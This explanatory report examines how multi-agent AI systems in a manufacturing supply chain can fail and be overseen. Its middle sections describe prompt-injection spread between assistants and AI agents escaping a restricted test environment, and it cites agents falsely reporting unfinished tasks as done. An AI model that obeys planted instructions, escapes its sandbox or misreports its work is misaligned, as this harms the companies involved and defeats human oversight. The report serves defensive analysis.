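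Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found that errors spread much less when they started with a single agent than when they were in the input that all agents shared. They planted errors in six team designs that answered questions from Wikipedia articles, using three Qwen models. An error in the shared input lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model, Qwen3.5-122B, was the most accurate when no errors were planted but still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong.

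The two studies measured different things, since an agent can rely on a false notice and still get the final answer right. But their results probably also differ because of what the other agents could check. Those in the Qwen tests still had the correct source material, while those in Xie and colleagues' teams had received no newer notice. A planner at A could likewise check E's figures against stock or sales data that did not come through E. Neither study involved factories or separate companies, so the percentages don't carry over to a supply chain.

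### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. This is called prompt injection. A supplier's quality certificate might contain an instruction addressed to any agent that reads it. If C's agent obeys it and repeats it in a report to A, A's agent may obey it too, even though the attacker never had access to A. A rule-based agent that reads only the numbers in fixed fields would ignore the instruction.

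*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this kind of spread between AI assistants that belonged to different people and were linked only by reading and writing files their users exchanged. The 36 simulated workflows had 3 to 12 assistants each and covered office and personal tasks such as customer support, software development and planning social events. Each simulation began with one planted document.

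| Model | Assistants that took up the planted goal | Chance of taking it up after reading an infected file | Runs in which it passed through at least four assistants in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% |

These figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The researchers tuned the attack to each model, which took 4,002 development runs for Luna. All assistants in a simulation used the same model, and their software did not screen what they stored in memory. The researchers stopped working on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, before they had an attack that spread reliably.

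After the first infections, the attack kept spreading through files. In a larger simulation with 30 assistants, one document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and directly or indirectly caused 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended the outbreak, because the next infected file could start it again. Companies in a supply chain keep certificates, drawings and delivery notes for years, so an infected file could restart an outbreak long after the first attack.

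Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a milder conclusion in *Mind Viruses*, calling the risk "real but currently limited". They tested whether ideas could spread through a team of six coding agents and along chains of agents that met briefly and then lost their working memory. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. A message calling for AI supremacy took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune.

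That resistance may help less in purchasing. A model can recognise a call for AI supremacy as harmful, but an instruction to prefer one foundry or to order 10% more looks like normal business. Presentation made a similar difference when Xie and colleagues planted false claims from outside. Bare claims rarely affected the final result, but in five of the six frameworks, claims presented as company policy or urgent security notices corrupted it in 77% to 100% of runs.

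The content also changed on the way. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, a message about dependence on American technology became one about dependence on Linux computers. A filter that searches for the original wording would miss the later versions.

People already plant such instructions outside laboratories. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report cites a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count covers posts, so it doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

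### When the last agent runs a machine

A person can still discard the result if the last agent in the chain only writes reports, but if that agent can start a machine, a misleading message may cause scrap or an injury before anyone reads it. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) compares designs in which agents can act on machines directly. Each factory module has its own tool server, a program through which language-model agents can call the module's functions, and the agents coordinate by exchanging messages. They can reroute production after a fault, but this flexibility also gives a misleading message more ways to affect the machines.

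Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested planted text on simulated household robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Text in one robot's input changed what other robots did, because the model chose actions for all of them in a single request. Making a separate request for each robot reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The researchers ran each attack only five times per setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If E used a language model to plan for all four companies at once, text in B's data could similarly affect the slots E proposes to C and D.

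A command that reaches a controller may still have little effect. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of attacks on the controllers that run industrial equipment, points out that the control program may overwrite a valid command, or the command may not last long enough to change the process. Protective checks at the machine can also block it.

A capable agent with access can get much further. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory at the consulting firm Booz Allen. They went from a breach at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen was testing the models as attackers, so the result doesn't show that a sentence planted in a message could make a foundry's own agent do the same.

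All these results come from simulations, prototypes or laboratories. Attackers have also affected working plants, and *PLCBench* names Stuxnet, BlackEnergy and Triton as examples. All three predate language-model agents, so they are evidence that outsiders can reach industrial equipment, but not that instructions can spread there from agent to agent.

### What each defence misses

A common vocabulary would resolve the ambiguity about the delivery date. Traders already have one, the Incoterms of the International Chamber of Commerce, which specify for each type of sale whether the seller delivers by handing the goods to a carrier or by getting them to the destination. But a vocabulary covers only the terms that somebody thought to define. It also doesn't help when a number is wrong, because everyone already reads "105,000 units" the same way.

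Fixed message formats reject missing quantities and impossible dates, and a field that accepts only numbers can't contain a hidden written instruction. But these formats can't detect when two companies interpret the same valid date differently. Most orders also include free text in remarks, drawings or certificates, where an attacker can still place an instruction.

Plausibility limits are the best defence against the misread chart. Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest testing whether the procurement and production agents flag a tenfold jump in orders and whether the logistics agent compares shipments with the factory's capacity. The delivery date would pass any such limit because it is only a day off, and so would a planted instruction that raises every order by 10%. A tighter limit would catch more errors but also stop more genuine orders.

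Origin labels, also called taint tracing, mark each piece of data with its source and stay with the data as it moves. In the manufacturing scenario, they would show the production agent that the forecast and the material order had the same origin. But a label doesn't show whether a figure is true, and the misread figure came from a trusted internal agent. The label can also be lost when an agent rephrases the data, or when B removes it to keep its suppliers secret.

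A system that labels messages also needs some power to block them. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into single claims, traces where they came from, checks doubtful ones and sends false ones back. Depending on the setting, it kept the final result free of the planted error in 89% to 94% of runs. When the researchers left the checks on but switched off the blocking, only 3% of runs stayed free of the error, about the same as with no filter. The strictest setting took an average of 218 seconds per usable result, too slow for the Stuttgart bidding rounds, where agents waited five or ten seconds for a reply.

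Asking agents to review their own messages took far fewer resources but kept only 1% to 19% of runs clean when the false claim looked official. Self-review probably did worse than the short warning in *Mind Viruses* because a false company policy looks like any other policy, while the warned agents had to recognise strange, self-promoting ideas.

Restricted permissions limit the damage after an agent has accepted a bad message. For text from outside, Reid and colleagues' 2026 report recommends a separate agent that can read and rephrase it but not act on it. Rephrasing can break up a hidden instruction, but it can also change a date or drop a condition, so it may cause new misreadings. A list of permitted internet addresses would have blocked the main attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, because the attack needed an outside server. But such barriers can fail. According to the same paper, OpenAI's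 agents escaped from a restricted test environment in July 2026 and operated inside the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, for days before anyone noticed.

A's purchasing agent needs permission to buy castings, and even perfect barriers would leave that permission in place. A false stock figure or a misunderstood date can therefore make it buy the wrong quantity or buy for the wrong day without exceeding its permissions.

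## How much a human supervisor can follow, and how fast

When an agent acts on a wrong figure without exceeding its permissions, a person can still prevent the damage by stepping in soon enough. That person has to notice the problem, find the cause, reach someone at the other company and decide what to do. Then somebody has to bring the equipment to a safe state, a condition in which it can do no further harm. These steps use up a time budget. Oversight prevents the harm only if

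t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(reach) + t(decide) + t(make safe) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time between the wrong action and the damage.

### Three faults in the brake-housing chain

The times below are assumptions, but they show how much the budget differs from one fault to another.

| Step | Mistaken order for 400 housings | Wrong tool setting at C | Overheating furnace at B |
|---|---|---|---|
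| Notice | 12 hours | 24 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Diagnose | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Reach the other company | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | not needed |
| Decide | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Make safe | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 10 seconds |
| Total | 13 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes | 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Time until harm | 4 hours | 24 minutes, then another scrapped housing every 24 minutes | 90 seconds |

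A's agent places the mistaken order at seven in the evening, B starts its mould change at eleven, and A's planner arrives at seven the next morning. Nearly all of the total time passes before anyone notices the mistake. If an alert reached someone on duty at A within 15 minutes, the total would fall to 85 minutes, and B could cancel the mould change hours before it was due to start.

In the machining case, A's agent sends C a tool setting that makes a bore too wide, although the drawing still shows the right size. C's gauge rejects the first housing after 24 minutes. By the time C reaches an engineer at A and settles which figure is correct, four housings are scrap and a fifth is in the machine. If the operator instead stops the machine at the first bad reading, before looking for the cause, C loses only one housing and part of a second. This works because a short stop at C is cheap and safe.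 Stopping at the first bad reading would not help if the drawing were also wrong, because every housing would then pass the gauge.

At the furnace, a person needs 110 seconds and has 90, so only automatic protection can act in time. Even when there is enough time, people don't respond reliably. The UK Health and Safety Executive's guidance, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, credits a low-integrity safety alarm and the operator who responds to it with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. If B's furnace would otherwise overheat dangerously once a year, B can assume that the alarm and operator reduce that to once in ten years at best.

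Detection is also slow in practice. Respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial security staff detected 41% of cyber incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in each of the two previous years (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). Dedicated monitoring software found 38% of the incidents, and human operators noticed 20%. Unlike a cyberattack, a mistaken order is not deliberately hidden, but it may be just as hard to spot if it looks like ordinary business.

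### When escalations form a queue

A supervisor rarely has only one problem to deal with. Suppose A's agents escalate cases to one planner at random times, the planner takes them in order of arrival, and handling times vary randomly around an average of five minutes. If λ is the number of cases that arrive per hour and μ the number the planner can handle per hour, here 12, then

share of time busy = λ / μ

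average time from arrival to resolution = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

| Escalations per hour | Planner busy | Average time to resolution | Cases that take more than an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 0.2% |
| 8 | 67% | 15 minutes | 2% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 37% |
| 12 | 100% | grows without limit | nearly all, in the end |

At ten cases an hour, the planner has ten free minutes in every hour, yet the average case takes 30 minutes, 25 of them spent waiting. At 11 an hour, the average doubles to 60 minutes. Cases wait because they arrive unevenly, and the planner can't use free time in a quiet period to handle cases that haven't arrived yet. If they arrived evenly, the planner could just keep up with 12 an hour. Varying handling times add to the delay. If every case took exactly five minutes, the average at ten an hour would be 17.5 minutes.

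At ten arrivals an hour, a second planner sharing the queue would cut the average time from 30 minutes to about six. This is expensive because each planner would be busy only 42% of the time, which a manager looking for savings might see as waste.

Links between companies lengthen the queue because some cases take longer to handle. If reaching somebody at B, C or D adds 20 minutes to one case in five, the average handling time rises from five minutes to nine. Ten cases an hour then require 90 minutes of work per hour, which no single planner can do.

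The formula also assumes that cases arrive independently, but they don't after a shared fault. If E goes down, every agent that needs a slot may escalate within minutes. Suppose 12 extra cases arrive at once for a planner who already receives ten an hour. The planner can handle only two more an hour, so clearing the backlog takes six hours on average.

A can let urgent cases jump the queue. If two of the ten hourly cases are urgent and the planner interrupts other work for them, they take six minutes on average, and the other eight take 36 minutes instead of 30. This works only if someone or something labels the urgent cases correctly. An agent can easily rank a furnace failure as urgent, but the order for 400 housings looked routine, so it would have waited behind the urgent cases.

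### One person and several machines

The arithmetic differs for an operator who looks after several machines. Suppose each machine runs by itself for 25 minutes on average and then stops until the operator has spent five minutes on it. With perfect timing, one person could serve six machines, five of them running at any moment. With random timing, some machines stop while the operator is busy with another:

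| Machines per operator | Machines running on average | Average stop, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 8 minutes |
| 6 | 4.0 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 4.7 | 18 minutes |

Going from six machines to eight raises the average number running by only about 0.6. The delay has a limit, though, because a machine waiting for help makes no further requests.

Trading agents lack this limit. A's ordering agent can escalate one order and place 30 others while the planner works through the queue. A could have each agent pause all related orders until the planner answers. This would limit the queue, as happens with the machines, but a slow answer would delay good orders along with the doubtful one.

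### Alarm limits in control rooms

Operators of refineries and chemical plants faced this problem decades ago. The usual benchmarks come from *Alarm Systems*, guide 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA; fourth edition, 2024). According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the guide allows an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Many hazardous sites would struggle to meet these limits. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

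One alarm every ten minutes is six an hour, the rate in the top row of the queue table. The comparison is rough, because an operator can deal with many alarms in seconds each, while a disputed order may take much longer than five minutes. Still, a company that lets its agents escalate ten or eleven cases an hour to one person is planning for a load well above the control-room norm.

Alarm rates at an Australian gas plant were far above the limit. Explosions there on 25 September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, according to *Alarm handling*, a briefing note from HPOG, an oil and gas group that works on human performance. The control room received 300 to 400 alarms a day, two to three times the steady-state benchmark, and 8,500 in one incident, or 12 a minute. The operators had learned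 to disregard alarms because nobody can assess one every five seconds.

The obvious remedy is to remove alarms that need no action. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting the EEMUA limits may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant. A would face the same trade-off with its agents, because its planner would no longer see the types of case that A stopped escalating.

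### Automation bias and loss of skill

Giving a supervisor fewer cases doesn't guarantee a careful review. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated recommendation over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. Suppose A's agent submits 100 orders a week for approval and one of them is wrong. At five minutes an order, a planner would need more than eight hours to check them all, but could approve them all unchecked in much less time and still be right about 99.

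The philosophical paper *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on research into human supervision of machines. It calls monitoring the hardest part of a supervisor's job to do well over time. Attention drifts, and people get used to readings that should alarm them. The paper also cites empirical work by Faas and colleagues on how human involvement can make a decision look legitimate when the person did not really control it.

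An agent's own account of its work can mislead a reviewer too. In a live test cited by Baum and colleagues, Shapira and colleagues found 11 types of failure in working agents. Sometimes agents reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed they had not. A planner at A should therefore check B's confirmation, not just the agent's summary of it.

Supervisors also lose the ability to do the work themselves. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that people who monitor an automatic process are expected to take over when it fails, but monitoring doesn't exercise the skills they need to do so. In studies Bainbridge cites, process operators had to move a plant to a new operating level. Experienced operators brought the output to the target quickly and smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators made it swing above and below the target.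 Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored for years may control the plant like a beginner when taking over.

The evidence Bainbridge cites concerns manual control of a process, so applying it to purchasing is a plausible inference. Sterman's Beer Game players made a similar mistake when they overlooked goods already on the way. A planner who has not placed an order by hand for two years might well do the same on the first morning without the agent. That morning would probably be difficult, because agents tend to fail or hand over when conditions are unusual.

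### Running the plant by hand

Manual fallback means that people keep production going after the automatic systems have failed. In a survey that SANS (2026) presented on 10 November, 15% of the 696 respondents considered themselves fully capable of sustaining safe production in critical processes this way for more than 48 hours without the plant's central control systems, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026). Another 34% considered themselves partially capable.

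Forty-eight hours is also a modest test. Hinton reports that the plant or system was down for eight to 30 days in 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey, and for one to three months in 11%.

Senior managers were much more confident. In a separate SANS survey, all the security executives who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised their office computer systems. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% expected to manage for a time with manual controls. Hinton warns that the questions in the two surveys differed and that SANS did not disclose how many executives took part. An office failure that leaves the control systems intact is also less severe than losing those systems, so the difference in questions may explain part of the gap. But only 14% of the executives reported routine technical tests, and 58% of their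 programmes required plant managers and frontline operators to attend drills, compared with 83% for office IT security staff.

Practice seems to speed up recovery, although the evidence is weak. Among organisations in the SANS survey that test their plans every year and include control systems in their recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are forecasts by the people responsible, and better-run companies may be more likely both to test their plans and to recover quickly. Hinton cites a finding by the data-protection company Cohesity that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned. Seven security vendors sponsored the SANS survey, and several sell monitoring tools, so they benefit if industry looks unprepared.

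Companies also depend on a few people who know the plant. Muncaster reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their security work and incident response. A third were using AI or automation to make up for staff shortages. If Bainbridge is right, this leaves the remaining staff with less practice at the work they would have to take over if the automation failed.

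The SANS question covers the plant but not its dealings with other companies. If A's ordering agents fail, the planners need phone numbers, current stock figures, a list of open orders and enough time. Suppose A has 300 suppliers and has to make one five-minute decision a day for each. That is 25 hours of work, more than three planners could finish in eight-hour shifts. A would have to decide beforehand which parts come first, and brake housings would probably be near the top. Where E runs the schedule, A, B, C and D also need a way to agree on slots without it. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026), from the security vendor Waterfall Security Solutions, recommends fast recovery or manual fallbacks for critical systems that outside companies run, citing a crippled system at Collins Aerospace that disrupted flights for weeks.

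A could keep its planners in practice by having them place real orders by hand one day a month. Its costs might rise a little on those days, but A would learn how many orders its staff can actually handle. 40% of the SANS respondents could not say this about their plants.

### Whether software should supervise software

If people notice problems too late, fall behind and lose their skills, a company might do better to have other software supervise. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues this from the viewpoint of operations management. The paper says a company should first define what oversight has to achieve, then compare people and machines on speed, reliability, cost and precision, and combine them where neither is better on every count. Human supervisors may be ill, badly trained or under pressure from unscrupulous managers, while a program with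 fixed limits behaves predictably. Salgado-Criado also cites research by Green and Kak suggesting that a human supervisor can create a false sense of security.

His examples vary in strength. Anti-money-laundering teams at banks receive too many alerts, and automating the minor ones can leave people more time for serious cases. He also uses the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima to show the limits of human oversight. Fukushima is a poor example because a tsunami knocked out the plant's power. Where operators misunderstood what an automated system was doing, a clearer system might have helped as much as an automatic supervisor.

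Filtering also saves less time because the software will mostly take the easy cases and leave the hard ones. Suppose software at A resolves half of the ten hourly escalations. If the easy cases took two minutes each and the hard ones take eight, the average time to resolution for the remaining five falls only from 30 minutes to 24. It would fall to nine minutes if the remaining cases still took five minutes each.

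Supervising software may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose an agent gets 10 out of 1,000 orders wrong. A checker that misses a tenth of errors at random lets one through on average. If half of the errors come from a cause that also misleads the checker, such as a false sales figure that both read, it lets through all five of those and, on average, half an error from the rest. Xie and colleagues found the same weakness when false claims spread through teams that included a reviewer. Using a different model for the checker helps only with errors that come from the model. For the 400 housings, A would need a checker that reads something other than the sales figure, such as the stock of finished cars or last year's orders.

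The other objection is that software can't be held responsible for harm. Salgado-Criado replies that nobody expects a lift to have a human operator who takes the blame. If it injures someone, the manufacturer, the maintenance company or even the user may be responsible, although no person made the decision that caused the accident. This is a good reply to the claim that a person must approve every action. But a lift still depends on people and companies who chose its design, set its maintenance schedule and can explain those choices, and an automated supervisor needs people and companies in the same roles.

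### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues accept that people can't follow an agent action by action. In their approach, which they call anticipatory oversight, people do most of their work before and after the agent acts. The principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, writes an agenda that covers the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a case to a person. After the agent has worked within this agenda, the principal examines patterns in what it did and revises the agenda for the next round.

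The agenda covers more than spending limits. A's planner might write that the assembly line should never have less than two days of housings, that the agent must escalate any weekly order more than 30% above normal, and that it should not push B into night shifts to save a small amount. In the weekly inspection, the planner might see that the agent has started ordering every batch a day early. No single early order would look wrong, but the pattern could lead the planner to discover that A and B define the delivery date differently.

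This approach shortens the queue only if people can do the inspection. Baum and colleagues reject a system that produces a million justifications nobody can read, and they require that revisions reach the agent before the next inspection. If a company can't meet such conditions, they would postpone the deployment. They also admit that documented agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. A planner could sign the inspection record every Friday without reading anything, just as a planner could approve all 100 orders without reading them.

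The paper argues that the principal owes an explanation to those the agent harms, even if the agenda was sound and nobody could have foreseen the harm, because the principal had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Owing an explanation is separate from deserving blame or having to pay compensation. If the agenda was sound but the software failed to follow it, the software's provider has to answer as well.

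Baum and colleagues developed this account for a single person who supervises one or more agents. They see no technical obstacle to adding more principals, but write that their analysis of responsibility does not extend, without further work, to agents that negotiate jointly, to several people who share oversight, or to a principal that is an institution. The brake-housing chain has all three features, and the last applies even to A alone. A's planner can still use the method to supervise A's agent, and B's shift leader can do the same at the foundry. But each would inspect only one side of the exchange, and neither would be assigned to examine what the two agents did together or have the records to do so.

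## Why one central controller cannot run the whole network

One central controller cannot run the whole network, though it would be an obvious remedy if each supervisor sees only one side of an exchange. In the brake-housing chain, scheduling service E would be the natural choice, but companies keep some figures private and nobody has legal authority over all of them. A merger or a new law could weaken these two limits, because they follow from how business is organised. Signals also arrive late, and a central controller can itself fail. These last two problems are mainly technical and would remain even if A owned the whole chain.

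### Figures that companies keep private

Suppose A wants B to run an extra night shift. A knows what the shift is worth to it, and B knows what it would cost. If E asks them for these figures to decide whether the shift should run, A has reason to understate the value to get a lower price, and B has reason to overstate the cost.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure fully solves this problem. They consider one buyer and one seller whose valuations are independent and private, with ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. No set of rules can then meet all of these conditions:

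- both sides do best by reporting honestly
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider adds money
- every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost takes place

Suppose A's value and B's cost are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best possible rules then allow a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this if A and B each name a price at the same moment and trade at the average when A's is higher. In equilibrium, B asks for two thirds of its cost plus 1/4, and A offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. If the shift costs B 0.40 and is worth 0.60 to A, B asks for 0.52 and A offers 0.48, so they don't trade, although both would gain at a price of 0.50.

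If A and B trade only when the gap g between value and cost is at least t, their expected gain is

∫ₜ¹ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6 − t²/2 + t³/3

| Arrangement | Smallest gap at which they trade | Worthwhile trades made | Expected gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both figures are known | 0 | 100% | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary rules without a subsidy | 1/4 | 56% | 9/64 | 84% |
| An intermediary maximises its own profit | 1/2 | 25% | 1/12 | 50% |

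The best rules lose 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gain, because the lost trades are the least valuable ones. An outsider could pay for full efficiency, but the subsidy would have to average at least 1/6, which is as much as all the trades are worth. The last row shows the risk of A and B being able to trade only through E. If E maximised its own profit, it would block three quarters of the worthwhile trades and keep half of the remaining gain.

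The 84% figure holds only for this example. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best rules secure at least half of the possible gain, whatever the distributions of value and cost, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had only placed the worst case between about 32% and 74%.

The loss shrinks as the number of traders grows, according to Gresik and Satterthwaite's *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*. That helps A when it buys standard bolts, but not when only B has the right moulds. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that two parties can still trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough.

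The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, so A's and B's own agents face the same loss, and the theorem isn't an argument for leaving the matter to them. A central controller could avoid the loss if it had the power to compel both companies. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier researchers had found efficient rules that need no subsidy, but under those rules some participants may expect to lose and would refuse to join. An owner of both companies could order the night shift. Central control would then do better because of its authority, which a more capable scheduling program at E would not provide.

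### Authority, delay and divided information

Reid and colleagues write that each organisation "loses unilateral reach" when several run agents in a shared environment. A, B, C and D could give E authority by contract, but B also casts parts for other customers, and D carries other companies' goods. If E ordered B to cast brake housings first, B might break its other contracts. E would need those customers to sign too, then their other suppliers, with no obvious place to stop.

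Some of the delay is also by choice. A message crosses a continent in well under a second, but companies often send planning data only once an hour or once a day. More frequent reports would give E more current data but would not let it control B's furnace, which needs corrections several times a second and must stay safe when the connection is down.

A controller is also limited by how many different responses it has. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described this limit in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. If D disturbances each need a different response and the controller has only R responses, it can't reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. Suppose B's foundry can go wrong in 12 ways, each with its own remedy. If E can only order "run" or "stop", at least six different outcomes remain, and B wants just one, so two commands aren't enough. The law doesn't imply that control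 has to be local, because E could satisfy it with 12 suitable commands and accurate data about which one to use.

Dividing control has its own drawback, because proportional rules may no longer be best. Suppose two machines centre a part on a conveyor. The first knows exactly how far the part is out of position, but moving it costs money. The second moves it for free but has an imprecise sensor. Under a proportional rule, the first machine might always correct 4% of the error. *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) showed that such rules are not always best when two controllers have different information. Engineers had conjectured that they were, but this had been established only for a single controller with perfect memory.

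In Witsenhausen's problem, the cost to minimise is

k² × E[(first correction)²] + E[(remaining error)²]

With his values, k is 0.2, and the standard deviation is 5 for the starting error and 1 for the sensor's error. The best proportional rules give a cost of 0.96. If the first machine instead moves every part to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer, the cost falls to about 0.40, because the movement also signals the part's position to the second machine, which can nearly always tell which of the two it is. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) gives the exact conditions under which this kind of signalling beats the best proportional rules. It never does if the starting error's standard deviation is at most half the sensor's. Above that, it does only when k is below a threshold, so that the first machine's corrections add little enough to the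 cost.

This counterexample is closer to an argument for central control than against it, though it is sometimes read the other way. A single controller with the exact measurement would leave the whole correction to the second machine and incur no penalty. But two companies that tune their controllers separately, each with a sensible rule, can miss a much better joint solution.

### Stopping everything at once

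A central controller might still be worth having just for emergencies, to stop the whole network at once. At present nobody can do that, because each company can stop only its own equipment, and E can stop proposing slots but can't switch off a furnace.

If the companies created such a button by contract, they would have to decide who may use it. Suppose each company raises a false alarm once in 100 days. If any of the five could stop the network, it would stop by mistake about every 20 days. If any of A's 300 suppliers could also stop it, it would stop by mistake about three times a day. The companies could require two of them to agree, but in a real emergency the network would then keep running until the second one agreed.

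The stop command would also have to mean something different at each site. B can stop pouring, but if it cuts the power to a full furnace, the metal solidifies inside and can damage the lining. The cooling water has to keep running while the furnace is hot. D's trucks can't stop on a motorway. They have to reach a depot, and they may be carrying medicine or food for other customers.

Stopping one plant can create a hazard at another. Suppose B's cooling water comes from pumps at a neighbouring factory, or a chemical plant relies on a supplier's nitrogen to keep oxygen away from flammable liquids. Shutting down the pumps or the nitrogen supply would endanger a plant that had been running safely. E might not know about either connection, since companies don't order cooling water through a scheduling service.

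Under a more practical command, all agents would stop making new commitments while people at each site finish or secure the work in progress. Sites that supply water, gas or power to others would shut down last, if at all. E could send this command to everyone, and the companies could reverse it at little cost. It would not have prevented the mistaken order for 400 housings, because nobody knew on Tuesday night that anything was wrong.

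### The Iberian blackout

Electricity grids already have central operators, with far more authority than E could expect. On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, ran the transmission grid, but many companies owned the power stations.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Two accounts of its findings, the panel's own media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page report, give this sequence:

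| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power oscillates in the grid, and operators in Spain and France damp the oscillations |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises in many places while wind and solar output falls |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW start to disconnect across several provinces |
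| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The 22 seconds between the disconnection at Granada and the loss of synchronism were too short for control room operators to diagnose the problem and respond by hand.

The operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left the lines carrying less power. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, a component of alternating current that raises the voltage unless other equipment absorbs it. These measures therefore raised the voltage, although it stayed within limits at first.

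Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Other plants then disconnected to protect themselves, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage again. Some were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules allowed. Red Eléctrica also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff switched them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Staff had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations, and had no time to reconnect them.

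During the Iberian blackout, the automatic emergency plans worked as designed but failed because they cut off customers to balance a shortage of generation, when the problem was high voltage. Bialek (2026), a power engineer at Imperial College London, explains in the presentation *Iberian blackout* that the cuts made the problem worse. The disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power, and the lines carried even less power without them. A network-wide stop for factories could fail in the same way if it were designed for a different fault from the one that occurred.

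Red Eléctrica's authority also had gaps. Several conventional power stations provided less voltage control than the rules required and faced no financial penalty. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica had already identified the weak requirements for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. The operator also had little information about rooftop solar panels, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose. Even the investigators struggled to get good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

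The operator may have made mistakes. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that an official investigation in June 2025 blamed "bad planning" by the grid operator and errors at conventional plants. According to Bialek, the Spanish regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and power companies in April 2026. The expert panel did not assign liability.

None of this suggests that Spain would be better off without a grid operator. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of voltage control could have prevented the collapse. The panel recommends better real-time data for operators and joint emergency drills, which would strengthen central control. It also recommends reactors that switch automatically and generators that react to voltage by themselves, which would move the response closer to the equipment.

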